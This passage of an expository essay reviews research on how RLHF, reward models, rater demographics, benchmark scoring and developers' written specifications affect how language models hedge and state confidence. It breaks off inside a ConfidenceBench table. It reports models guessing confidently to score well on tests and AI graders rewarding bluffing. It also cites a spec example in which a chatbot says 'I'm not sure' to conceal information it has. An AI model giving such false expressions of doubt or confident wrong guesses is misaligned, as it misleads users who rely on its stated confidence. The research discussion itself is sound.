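Training on preferences also affects models' confidence ratings. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two pairs of models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. One model in each pair had learned only from fine-tuning examples, and its ratings were spread over much of the scale. The other had also learned from preference data, and its ratings clustered near the top. This happened with both RLHF and direct preference optimization,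 which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model.

The researchers then gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence rating attached and one with a low rating. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the dataset marked the answer as rejected. Raters probably didn't teach them this directly, because preference data seldom contain confidence ratings. The reward models may have generalised from confident wording or some other feature of the answers that raters chose.

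A model can state higher confidence without becoming worse calibrated. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of their 12 comparisons. On the common-sense questions, for example, its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, while its ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Its confidence would then have risen from about 92.6% to 93.7%, a smaller increase than in its accuracy.

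The researchers tested two corrections. The first retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during RLHF:

r = a + 2(a − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the adjusted reward, a is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 3 receives a reward of 4.6 with 90% confidence and 1.4 with 10% confidence. An answer that scores −1 receives −2.6 with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 10%. High confidence therefore increases the reward only when the answer scores above the running average.

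On the common-sense questions, the first correction reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.121 and the second reduced it to 0.046, with little change in accuracy. But discrimination hardly improved. After ordinary RLHF, a randomly chosen right answer had a 58.2% chance of having a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one (counting ties as half, so chance is 50%). The figure was 55.7% with the first correction and 58.4% with the second. Like the Beijing students with their "100%", the model was mainly too confident overall, and scaling down its confidence didn't help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

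The first correction relies on which answers raters chose and the second on the reward model's scores. Neither uses the true answers to the questions, so both could reward confidence in a wrong answer that raters would like.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about stated confidence. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained with RLHF, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models computed for their answers, often with half the ECE. This doesn't contradict Leng and colleagues, because Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in the same finished models, not one measure before and after RLHF. Some earlier studies had found that computed probabilities were very poorly calibrated after RLHF, so stated confidence could be better calibrated and still be too high.

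### Reward models in 2026

The models in *Relying on the Unreliable* date from 2023 or earlier, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found a bias against hedging in *One Bias After Another*, which tested five public reward models, including the old one from OpenAssistant. They compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The content was otherwise identical, so differences in accuracy couldn't explain lower scores for the hedged versions.

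The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one, and how far that share fell when only the right answer had a hedge. They then repeated the test after removing the bias. These are the falls in percentage points, averaged over four tests:

| Reward model | Original | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Allen AI, based on Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
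| Skywork, based on Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, based on Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

The OpenAssistant model had less accuracy to lose, because its accuracy was close to chance even without hedges. But the newer models also did worse at comparing a wrong answer with a hedge to the same wrong answer without one, which requires no knowledge. The hedged version is better because it warns the reader. The OpenAssistant model scored it higher in 27% to 39% of cases, depending on the test. The Llama-based Skywork model, which led a public ranking of reward models, did so in only 1% to 10%. The main exception was the Allen AI model, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time on one of the four tests.

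This is strong evidence of a bias in reward models, but it isn't direct evidence about people. Skywork's developers used AI as well as people to select their preference data, and the experiment tested only one English hedge.

To remove the bias, Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. They averaged the activations for hedged answers and for plain answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then deleted the part of each activation that lay along this direction. The penalty almost disappeared, while average accuracy on a standard test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

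Removing the bias also showed that the general penalty on hedging had hidden some information in the Llama-based Skywork reward model about which answers deserved doubt. Before the change, the model nearly always favoured the plain version of a correct answer on a general-knowledge test, whether or not it had ranked that answer first. Afterwards, it favoured the plain version 65% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer first and 34% of the time when it had not.

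The same method worked less well on explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. In the Qwen-based 8B model, it raised the correlation between the favoured label and the model's own correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Llama-based Skywork model, the full correction lowered this correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because it removed useful information along with the bias.

Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so it is unclear how much more such a model would hedge. A penalty on hedging in public reward models doesn't mean that every new assistant hedges too little. GPT-6 Astra, for example, added many unsupported qualifications when revising scientific papers.

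### Knowledge and expression inside the model

A model that stops hedging may still have information that its answer is doubtful. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for that information in the activations of three small open models. They had each model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right, then fitted a formula to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.80, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

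They fitted a second formula to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. Each formula is a weighted sum of activations, and its weights define a direction. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v measures how closely they align:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For accuracy and stated confidence, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the Qwen model.

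Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions will also be nearly at right angles, so this result means the two signals are about as unrelated as random directions. Since a single pair of directions could miss a connection, Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random sets. After they deleted all ten accuracy directions, the activations still predicted stated confidence with 96% to 99% of their original explanatory power.

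This suggests that the model learned to express confidence largely separately from whatever lets it distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. That would make sense if it copied expressions of confidence from people's writing, for the reason Lin and colleagues gave. Preference training can't have created the separation, because it already existed in a base model. But preference training could raise a model's stated confidence without changing its internal signal of accuracy, much as the quiz player could drop "I'm probably wrong, but" without learning anything new.

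Consistent with this, adding or subtracting a confidence direction changed the models' stated confidence. The researchers took the direction from the base Qwen model and applied it to the version trained as an assistant. They could move the assistant's average stated confidence from its usual 88% to anywhere between 39% and 99%, so the direction had evidently survived the later training.

The two signals are related under some conditions. When Miao and Ungar found the directions by comparing average activations instead, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 in one layer. When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were partly opposed. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may connect the two signals better.

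The researchers used the accuracy signal to decide how far to raise or lower the model's stated confidence on each question, which reduced the ECE of the Mistral model on maths problems from 0.351 to 0.033. This required a record of which questions the model got right, whereas ordinary preference data record only which answer a rater preferred.

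## Who the raters are and whether it matters

A reward model learns the preferences of the people a developer hires to compare answers. If groups of people differ in how much they like hedged answers, a developer could change how its model hedges just by recruiting raters somewhere else.

### Documented rater pools

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its 2022 work through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Most of the 19 came from the United States or Southeast Asia, three-quarters were under 35, and the split between men and women was fairly even. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) states that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up half of OpenAI's raters. That figure probably comes from the same survey, in which case it describes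 nine or ten people.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that raters on an earlier OpenAI project were more likely to be white and American, so one company's pool of raters can change a lot in two years. Lodoen and Orchard describe Anthropic's early crowd workers as largely white but don't give a percentage.

At least about 96% of OpenAI's 2022 data was in English, so some contractors were probably judging hedges in a second language. That could matter, since German-speaking accountants took "virtually certain" to mean a lower percentage than Americans did.

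Academic researchers have published much more about their raters. PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, contains ratings from 1,500 English-speaking people in 75 countries. Samples of 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom matched their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity, and the other participants came from 33 smaller national studies (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). More than 65% of the participants were white, and more than 40% came from the US and UK (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026, *PLURAL*). The other 73 countries averaged about 12 participants each, too few to establish any nation's norm.

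Community Alignment covers fewer countries with many more people in each. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected 233,319 comparisons in several languages from more than 3,500 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They balanced the raters by age, gender and ethnicity.

Commercial developers are less open. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) report in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that companies disclose little about how they train models on preferences. Users may now be raters too. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI trains on the replies. If so, some raters have never seen any instructions.

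### Following instructions or giving an opinion

A rater's background should matter less if she is applying someone else's standard. OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often their rankings of answers matched its researchers' rankings, with a rough cut-off at 75% agreement. A contractor in Manila who passed had shown she could judge answers much as the researchers in San Francisco did.

One of OpenAI's instructions to raters addressed hedging directly. If a user asks "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?", the answer should reject the false premise and not say "It's not totally clear". This is sensible, because there is no real doubt to express. But it means a rater could mark down a hedge because OpenAI told her to, regardless of her own preference.

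That example comes from the instructions for OpenAI's final evaluations, in which truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. While collecting the training data, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first. A confident guess can seem more helpful than "I'm not sure", so the same 40 people might have rewarded more hedging under the later instructions.

Anthropic's early raters had more freedom. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret" helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". The researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with models, and did not screen them for agreement. Lodoen and Orchard report an agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's raters and 76% for OpenAI's. We would expect this difference if Anthropic's raters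 relied more on their own standards, but the tasks also differed.

Instructions can also leave raters unsure whose standard to apply. OpenAI asked its contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, her community's standards or her own opinion. PRISM was clearer because it asked participants to score answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect" according to their own preferences. Who the raters are should therefore matter more in PRISM than in OpenAI's 2022 data.

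### How the mix of raters could change a model

Suppose two groups of raters compare "It's Nouakchott" with "I think it's Nouakchott". Raters in group A pick the plain answer 60% of the time, and raters in group B pick it 40% of the time. If group A makes 80% of the judgments, the plain answer's overall share is:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The plain answer then scores about 0.24 points higher than the hedged one under the Bradley–Terry formula (ln(0.56 / 0.44)). If group B makes 80% of the judgments instead, the plain answer's share falls to 44% and the hedged answer scores higher by the same amount.

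The effect on the trained model depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from its starting point. For a model that starts out giving each answer half the time, the ideal solution is:

| Who makes the judgments | Raters' choice of the plain answer | Model's use of it, β = 1 | Model's use of it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% group A | 56% | 56% | 92% |
| Half and half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
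| 80% group B | 44% | 44% | 8% |

With β at 0.1, changing the mix of raters turns a model that rarely hedges into one that nearly always does, although neither group picks the kind of answer it prefers more than 60% of the time. In an evenly split pool, the two preferences cancel out and the model hedges as often as it did at the start.

This example assumes that raters see pairs of answers that differ in hedging. Zhang and colleagues show that this assumption can easily fail. They asked 15,000 people in the same five countries which values they preferred in a chatbot's answers, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. The English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to the same question, often none expressed traditional values, so raters who wanted such an answer could not choose one.

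Hedging has a similar problem, because the models that Zhou and colleagues tested gave plain statements about 95% of the time by default. If a developer draws pairs of answers at random from such a model, fewer than one in ten will contain one plain answer and one with an epistemic marker. Recruiting more diverse raters wouldn't help much if the answers in most pairs didn't differ in hedging.

### Do groups of raters differ over hedging?

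Nobody seems to have published a study that compares how different groups of raters respond to hedges while holding correctness fixed, so the 60% and 40% in the example are invented. The real difference could be much smaller.

In a sample representative of the US population by sex, age and race, Black participants tended to rate the same email as more polite than other racial groups did. People often hedge to be polite, so groups that disagree about politeness may also disagree about hedges.

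Kirk and colleagues found some evidence that individual differences between raters may not matter much. They invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to several models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from all the participants' pooled ratings, and another had also adapted to each person's own past ratings. Participants only slightly preferred the personalised model to the pooled one. But both models had learned tastes that many people share, such as a liking for long answers and for agreement, and these could have hidden a modest disagreement about whether a model should say "I think".

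Community Alignment could be used to test for that disagreement. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers could look for sets in which one answer hedges, another doesn't, and both are right. If French raters chose the hedged answer more often than American raters, a difference in correctness couldn't be the reason. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which would help show whether they noticed the hedge.

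There may be few suitable sets of answers, though, because Zhang and colleagues generated them by asking a model for responses that "represent diverse values", not responses that express different degrees of confidence. And if the French and American raters read the answers in different languages, their ratings might differ because the hedging words differ in meaning, not because the raters prefer different amounts of hedging. Comparing age groups within one country would avoid the language problem, but it wouldn't show how norms differ between countries.

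PRISM would keep the language constant, but its participants wrote their own questions, so they rarely judged the same answers. Researchers would have to compare each person's ratings of several answers to one question, check the facts, and see whether the effect of a hedge varied by group. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found factual claims in only 12 of the 50 PRISM conversations they checked. At that rate, about 1,900 of the 8,011 conversations would be useful, and fewer still would contain both a hedged and a plain answer. The models also had to keep their answers under 50 words, which may have discouraged hedging.

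It would be simpler to run a new experiment, showing people from different countries the same correct answer with and without a hedge and asking which they prefer. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another preferred the hedged answer, researchers would need about 100 people per country, each judging one pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 52% and 48%, they would need about 2,400 per country.

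### What PRISM's participants asked for

PRISM's participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave before they talked to any model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these statements by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was the most common value, with 49% of participants asking for it, while 23% asked for the next most common, a mixture of helpfulness and friendliness.

Participants meant different things by truthfulness. Most asked only for answers that were "factual" or "accurate". Of those who said more, some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear all sides, and others wanted facts even if they were unpopular. These people could disagree about the same hedge. Someone who wants expert consensus might be happy with a plain statement of it, while someone who wants to hear all sides might think the statement hides a disagreement.

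Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call requests for an AI to admit uncertainty "quite common", but don't count them separately. They placed these requests under the broader values of prudence, which 18% of participants asked for, and interpretability, which 19% asked for. Prudence also includes asking the user clarifying questions and considering several viewpoints, so the share who asked for admissions of uncertainty was probably below 18%, if the coding was consistent. It may not have been, because a second person who coded a tenth of the statements agreed only moderately with the first.

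Participants with a graduate or professional degree were about 12 percentage points more likely to ask for prudence, and those from Germanic Europe about 21 points more likely. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tested many combinations of values and groups without predicting any result in advance, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They suggest that German scepticism about machines might explain the regional difference. If German speakers use more strengtheners, as Rathi and colleagues report, they may want more caution from a machine than from each other.

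People who ask for honesty about uncertainty may not reward it when they compare answers. In two of the 50 conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, the participant picked the answer with the most mistakes. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared PRISM's statements with the reasons raters gave for their choices in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Those reasons mostly concerned direct, correct answers, while PRISM's participants wrote more about tone, fairness and safety. Different people wrote the two sets of comments, so this doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But a reward model usually learns only from choices, so it might never learn about a wish that people express only when asked what an AI should be like.

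One HelpSteer2 example shows how little a rater's choice reveals without the reasons for it. A user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and the rater was given two answers, both admissions of not understanding the message, and preferred the longer one. Bell and colleagues note that we might guess the rater liked its detail, but the written reasons were that the shorter answer was dismissive and "a little snarky". The rater was therefore judging how to admit ignorance rather than whether to admit it.

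### Unstable ratings

Even a single rater may not have settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 pairs of PRISM ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

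Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the two exchanges were identical. They judged that in 57% of them, such as the greeting, the participant had no real preference to report. They had already selected cases with large differences, so this figure can't be generalized to all ratings.

Another participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. Hedges can seem either too, so a rater may judge "it depends" differently from one day to the next.

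Random choices would weaken a group's influence without reversing it. If raters in the pool that is 80% group A flipped a coin for a fifth of their judgments, the plain answer's share would fall from 56% to 54.8%, and its score advantage would fall from 0.24 to 0.19.

But inconsistency isn't always random. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful prompts are. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. If less consistent raters also tended to prefer more hedging, or less, averaging over more of them wouldn't remove the bias. A developer couldn't easily screen them out by background either, because demographic traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

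Working conditions might also affect what people prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress during rating could shift judgments in a consistent direction. In their mathematics, the overall preference is an average over raters' states, just as in the earlier example it was an average over groups. Suppose every rater picks the plain answer 50% of the time when fresh and 60% of the time when tired. If they make 60% of their judgments when tired, the overall share is:

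0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56

This is the same 56% as in the pool dominated by group A. Someone who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether the raters preferred plain answers because of their culture or because of their long shifts. Records of workload and breaks would help to separate the two, but public datasets seldom include them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but report no measurements, and they focus mainly on emotionally validating answers. It is unknown whether tiredness affects raters' preferences about hedging.

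### Whose judgment should count?

Suppose Japanese raters prefer more hedging than a developer's own researchers do. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of the raters' role and argues that the right response depends on which one applies. The developer should treat the preference as an error under the extension account, as useful information under the evidence account, and as a decision to respect under the authority account.

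On the extension account, raters apply the developer's judgment to more answers than its staff could read. Ouyang and colleagues took this view when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The Japanese raters' preference would then be an error, and the developer should retrain them or hire people who agree with it more. A representative pool would serve no purpose, because only the developer's norms count.

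On the evidence account, raters know something the developer doesn't. A developer who wants to know whether an answer deserves a hedge needs raters who know the subject, and their nationality matters only if it affects what they know. A developer who wants to know how Japanese readers will take the hedge needs a representative group of Japanese readers, and should also record how they split, because a 56% majority for plain answers means 44% chose otherwise.

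On the authority account, the raters' preference counts because of whom they represent, even if the developer thinks they are wrong. Coyne argues that raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to respect their decisions. Selecting raters for their agreement with researchers would undermine that authority. OpenAI's 2022 contractors don't meet these conditions. PRISM's British and American samples were representative in some respects, but no developer had agreed to follow their choices.

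Coyne recommends using different accounts for different questions. Developers could decide matters of style, since a company has some right to choose how its product sounds, and use raters as evidence about factual accuracy. Coyne doesn't discuss hedging, which involves both style and accuracy. Whether an answer is likely to be wrong is a factual question. Which words will convey that risk depends on the particular group of readers. How many minor doubts are worth mentioning is largely a matter of taste, and could be left to the developer or to users. A rater who only picks the better of two answers settles all three questions at once, and the reward model is trained on her choice without any record of which question decided it.

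Raters also have less authority over how a model expresses uncertainty than over its tone. A representative group of users could reasonably choose a chatty model over a formal one. But if they voted for answers without hedges in every case, the answers would be right no more often, and readers who couldn't check them would lose a warning about the doubtful ones.

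## Test scoring and developers' written rules

Recruiting different raters might change little, because developers also shape models by comparing their test scores, writing rules for their behavior and using other models to grade their answers. If these pressures are strong enough, a model could learn to sound sure regardless of where its raters live.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student whose best guess has a probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and zero from writing "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three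 different wrong dates. A random date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but under this scoring it still earns more on average than a blank.

Part of their theory explains why there are facts that models can only guess. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This result doesn't depend on which country's writers produced the text.

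Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use test scores when choosing training data and methods, so the scoring can influence a model that never trains on the tests. The influence is more direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score for each answer is the reward.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty, L, for each wrong answer:

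Expected score from answering = p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives:

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should say "I don't know". (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

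Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering. They want this done in the main tests because a model can do badly on a separate hallucination test and still keep its place on the popular leaderboards.

The argument is about whether a model answers, which is only part of how it expresses uncertainty. If a grader checks only whether the city is correct, "I think it's Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott" both score one point. Test scoring could therefore explain why models seldom say "I don't know", but not why they would drop "I think". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hedging and leaving out details are other ways to signal doubt, but don't analyze them.

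### Testing the proposal

A version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, added an experiment with 4,326 factual questions. The researchers applied a simple check against hallucination, in which a model answers twice and gives no answer if the two replies disagree. They scored the results twice, once by accuracy alone and once with a one-point penalty for errors, which they hadn't told the models about.

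| | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalised score | Penalised score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but one who penalised errors would adopt it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two replies and never abstain, so that result doesn't show that a model can abstain without lowering its score.

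Stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough, either. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers also didn't train a model under the new scoring. Their experiment shows that different tests would favour different methods, but it is still a guess that developers would respond by building models that admit ignorance more often.

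The table also contains evidence that scoring is not a complete explanation. Subtracting the penalised score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, and the remaining questions, answered neither rightly nor wrongly, are those the model declined. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of questions, compared with 7% for GPT-5, 4% for Grok 4 and 1% for Gemini 3 Pro. All four developers faced the same popular tests, so something else must account for much of the difference.

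Two OpenAI models differed even more. The older one, o4-mini, declined 2.6% of the questions and got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% and got 20.8% wrong. The older model was more accurate, at 20.6% to 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate when both were instructed always to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, reports a similar contrast between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI evidently released a model that looked less accurate than its predecessor, so a developer can resist the pressure from leaderboards.

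*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects that penalties don't account for how a model divides its probability among the possible answers. Suppose two models each put 40% on the right answer, but the first puts the remaining 60% on a wrong answer and the second puts it on "I don't know". The second is safer, and the paper proposes a score that takes the whole distribution into account. This is a fair criticism of penalties as a measurement, but these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

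### Rewarding honest confidence

The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between stated confidence and outcome, avoids the need to choose a threshold. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c. The expected score is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

Lower scores are better, and the model's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.21 if its stated confidence is 70% and 0.30 if it is 100%. Statisticians call such a score "proper" because reporting your real belief gives the best expected score.

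Developers can build the score into training by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The model's expected calibration error fell, but it got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on another set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

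The cause seems to be the model's habits before this training. Qwen3-8B and two other open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, and it pushes the model towards a confidence level in proportion to how often the model already states that level. A model that almost never says "30%" therefore has little chance to learn that "30%" would have received a higher reward.

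Wang and colleagues improved both calibration and discrimination under five reinforcement learning methods by first fine-tuning the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. Each example's target confidence was halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that particular answer. If the model solved a problem 60% of the time, its right answers got a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all its answers was still 60%.

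These results weaken the case that scoring overrides all other influences on the model. Even a scoring rule that rewards honesty acts on habits the model already has, which may come from its training text or its raters. The experiments covered only small models and numerical confidence, so the results might not hold for verbal hedges in larger models.

### Rules for expressing uncertainty

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

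1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Scoring answers by this ranking, unlike scoring them by accuracy, gives a model reasons both to hedge and to abstain. How often it should do either depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, and OpenAI gives no numbers. Suppose the scores are as follows: 1 point for a confident right answer, 0.8 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −3 for a confident wrong answer. The model should then abstain when it is less than 56% sure, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer confidently above 91%. If a confident wrong answer loses only 1.5 points, the model should stop hedging at 71%. People who find confident mistakes especially embarrassing would presumably choose the larger penalty, so two developers could agree on the ranking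 and still want very different amounts of hedging.

OpenAI also suggests wording, all of it in English. A model with no leading guess might say "I'm not sure", and one with a doubtful guess might say "I think" or "It might be". The rule on uncertainty doesn't mention other languages or cultures, and its sample phrases suit readers who take "I think" as a sign of doubt. Japanese speakers use their equivalent by default, so a model that translated the phrase could follow the rule but convey little doubt. OpenAI tells models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Leaving them out may sound more natural, but in Budescu's study of climate reports, adding numbers made readers' interpretations more similar across languages.

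A model could still follow local habits instead of this wording. The rule is a "guideline", the lowest level of authority in the Spec. Context can override guidelines without an explicit request, and OpenAI allows localisation to change them. The rule against misleading users is harder to override, so a model could adopt Japanese phrasing but shouldn't use it to hide real doubt.

Even so, OpenAI accepts some false expressions of doubt. In one of its examples, a company has told its chatbot not to reveal that it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks about this, OpenAI considers "I'm not sure" an acceptable answer. The reply is a way of refusing to answer, like that of the woman in Tepoztlán who said she wasn't very sure of her telephone number. A user who took it literally would wrongly conclude that the chatbot lacked the information.

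Anthropic's constitution calls for calibrated uncertainty but doesn't specify how to word it either. A Japanese and an American reader could both accept the rule but disagree about which sentence expresses the right amount of doubt.

### From written rules to training

When OpenAI announced the first Model Spec in 2024, it planned to use the document as guidance for researchers and for the people who give feedback for RLHF. Written rules can therefore reach a model through raters who apply them on the developer's behalf. OpenAI also planned to explore whether models could learn directly from the text.

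OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a looser connection between a developer's written rules and its training. OpenAI's staff train models towards the Spec and evaluate them against it, but they write it mainly for people to read. They usually aim it up to three months ahead of what current models do. They say that calibrated uncertainty may need different training techniques from those used for safety boundaries, for example. Models can also depart from the Spec because they learned something unintended in training. A rule about hedging is therefore weak evidence of how a model hedges.

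Dozens of OpenAI's employees have written parts of the Spec, and the company also considers public comments. Users influence the models more directly too. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. In August the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec. Some of the habits a model acquires through its developer's decisions may therefore have started with its users, though OpenAI doesn't say in the notes which countries' users complained about the caveats.

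### AI graders

Language models now do much of the grading, including on four of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined. One of these four is WildBench, the only one of the ten that gives any credit for "I don't know". Under its instructions, the grader gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to an answer that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some issues, which can include factual errors and hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a helpful-looking answer that is partly made up.

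This conclusion comes from reading the instructions, and a grader might apply them differently. As for graders' own preferences, the AI judges in the comparison described earlier favored answers that embraced uncertainty less than people did. Graders also sometimes accept long, wrong answers, even in mathematics, which rewards bluffing. None of this evidence isolates the effect of a phrase like "I think". A test could do so by giving graders the same answer with and without the phrase, as Fein and colleagues did with reward models.

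Replacing human raters with AI graders wouldn't remove human norms from training. An AI grader learns its preferences from text, raters and written rules, so it could pass on the preferences of people who never saw the new model's answers. If those people were mostly American, the grader might apply their norms for expressing uncertainty to answers in Japanese.

### Calibration across 15 models

For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Five of the models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing among four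 options and stating 25% confidence each time.

A Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the last column below gives the score each participant would have had if it had always stated a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
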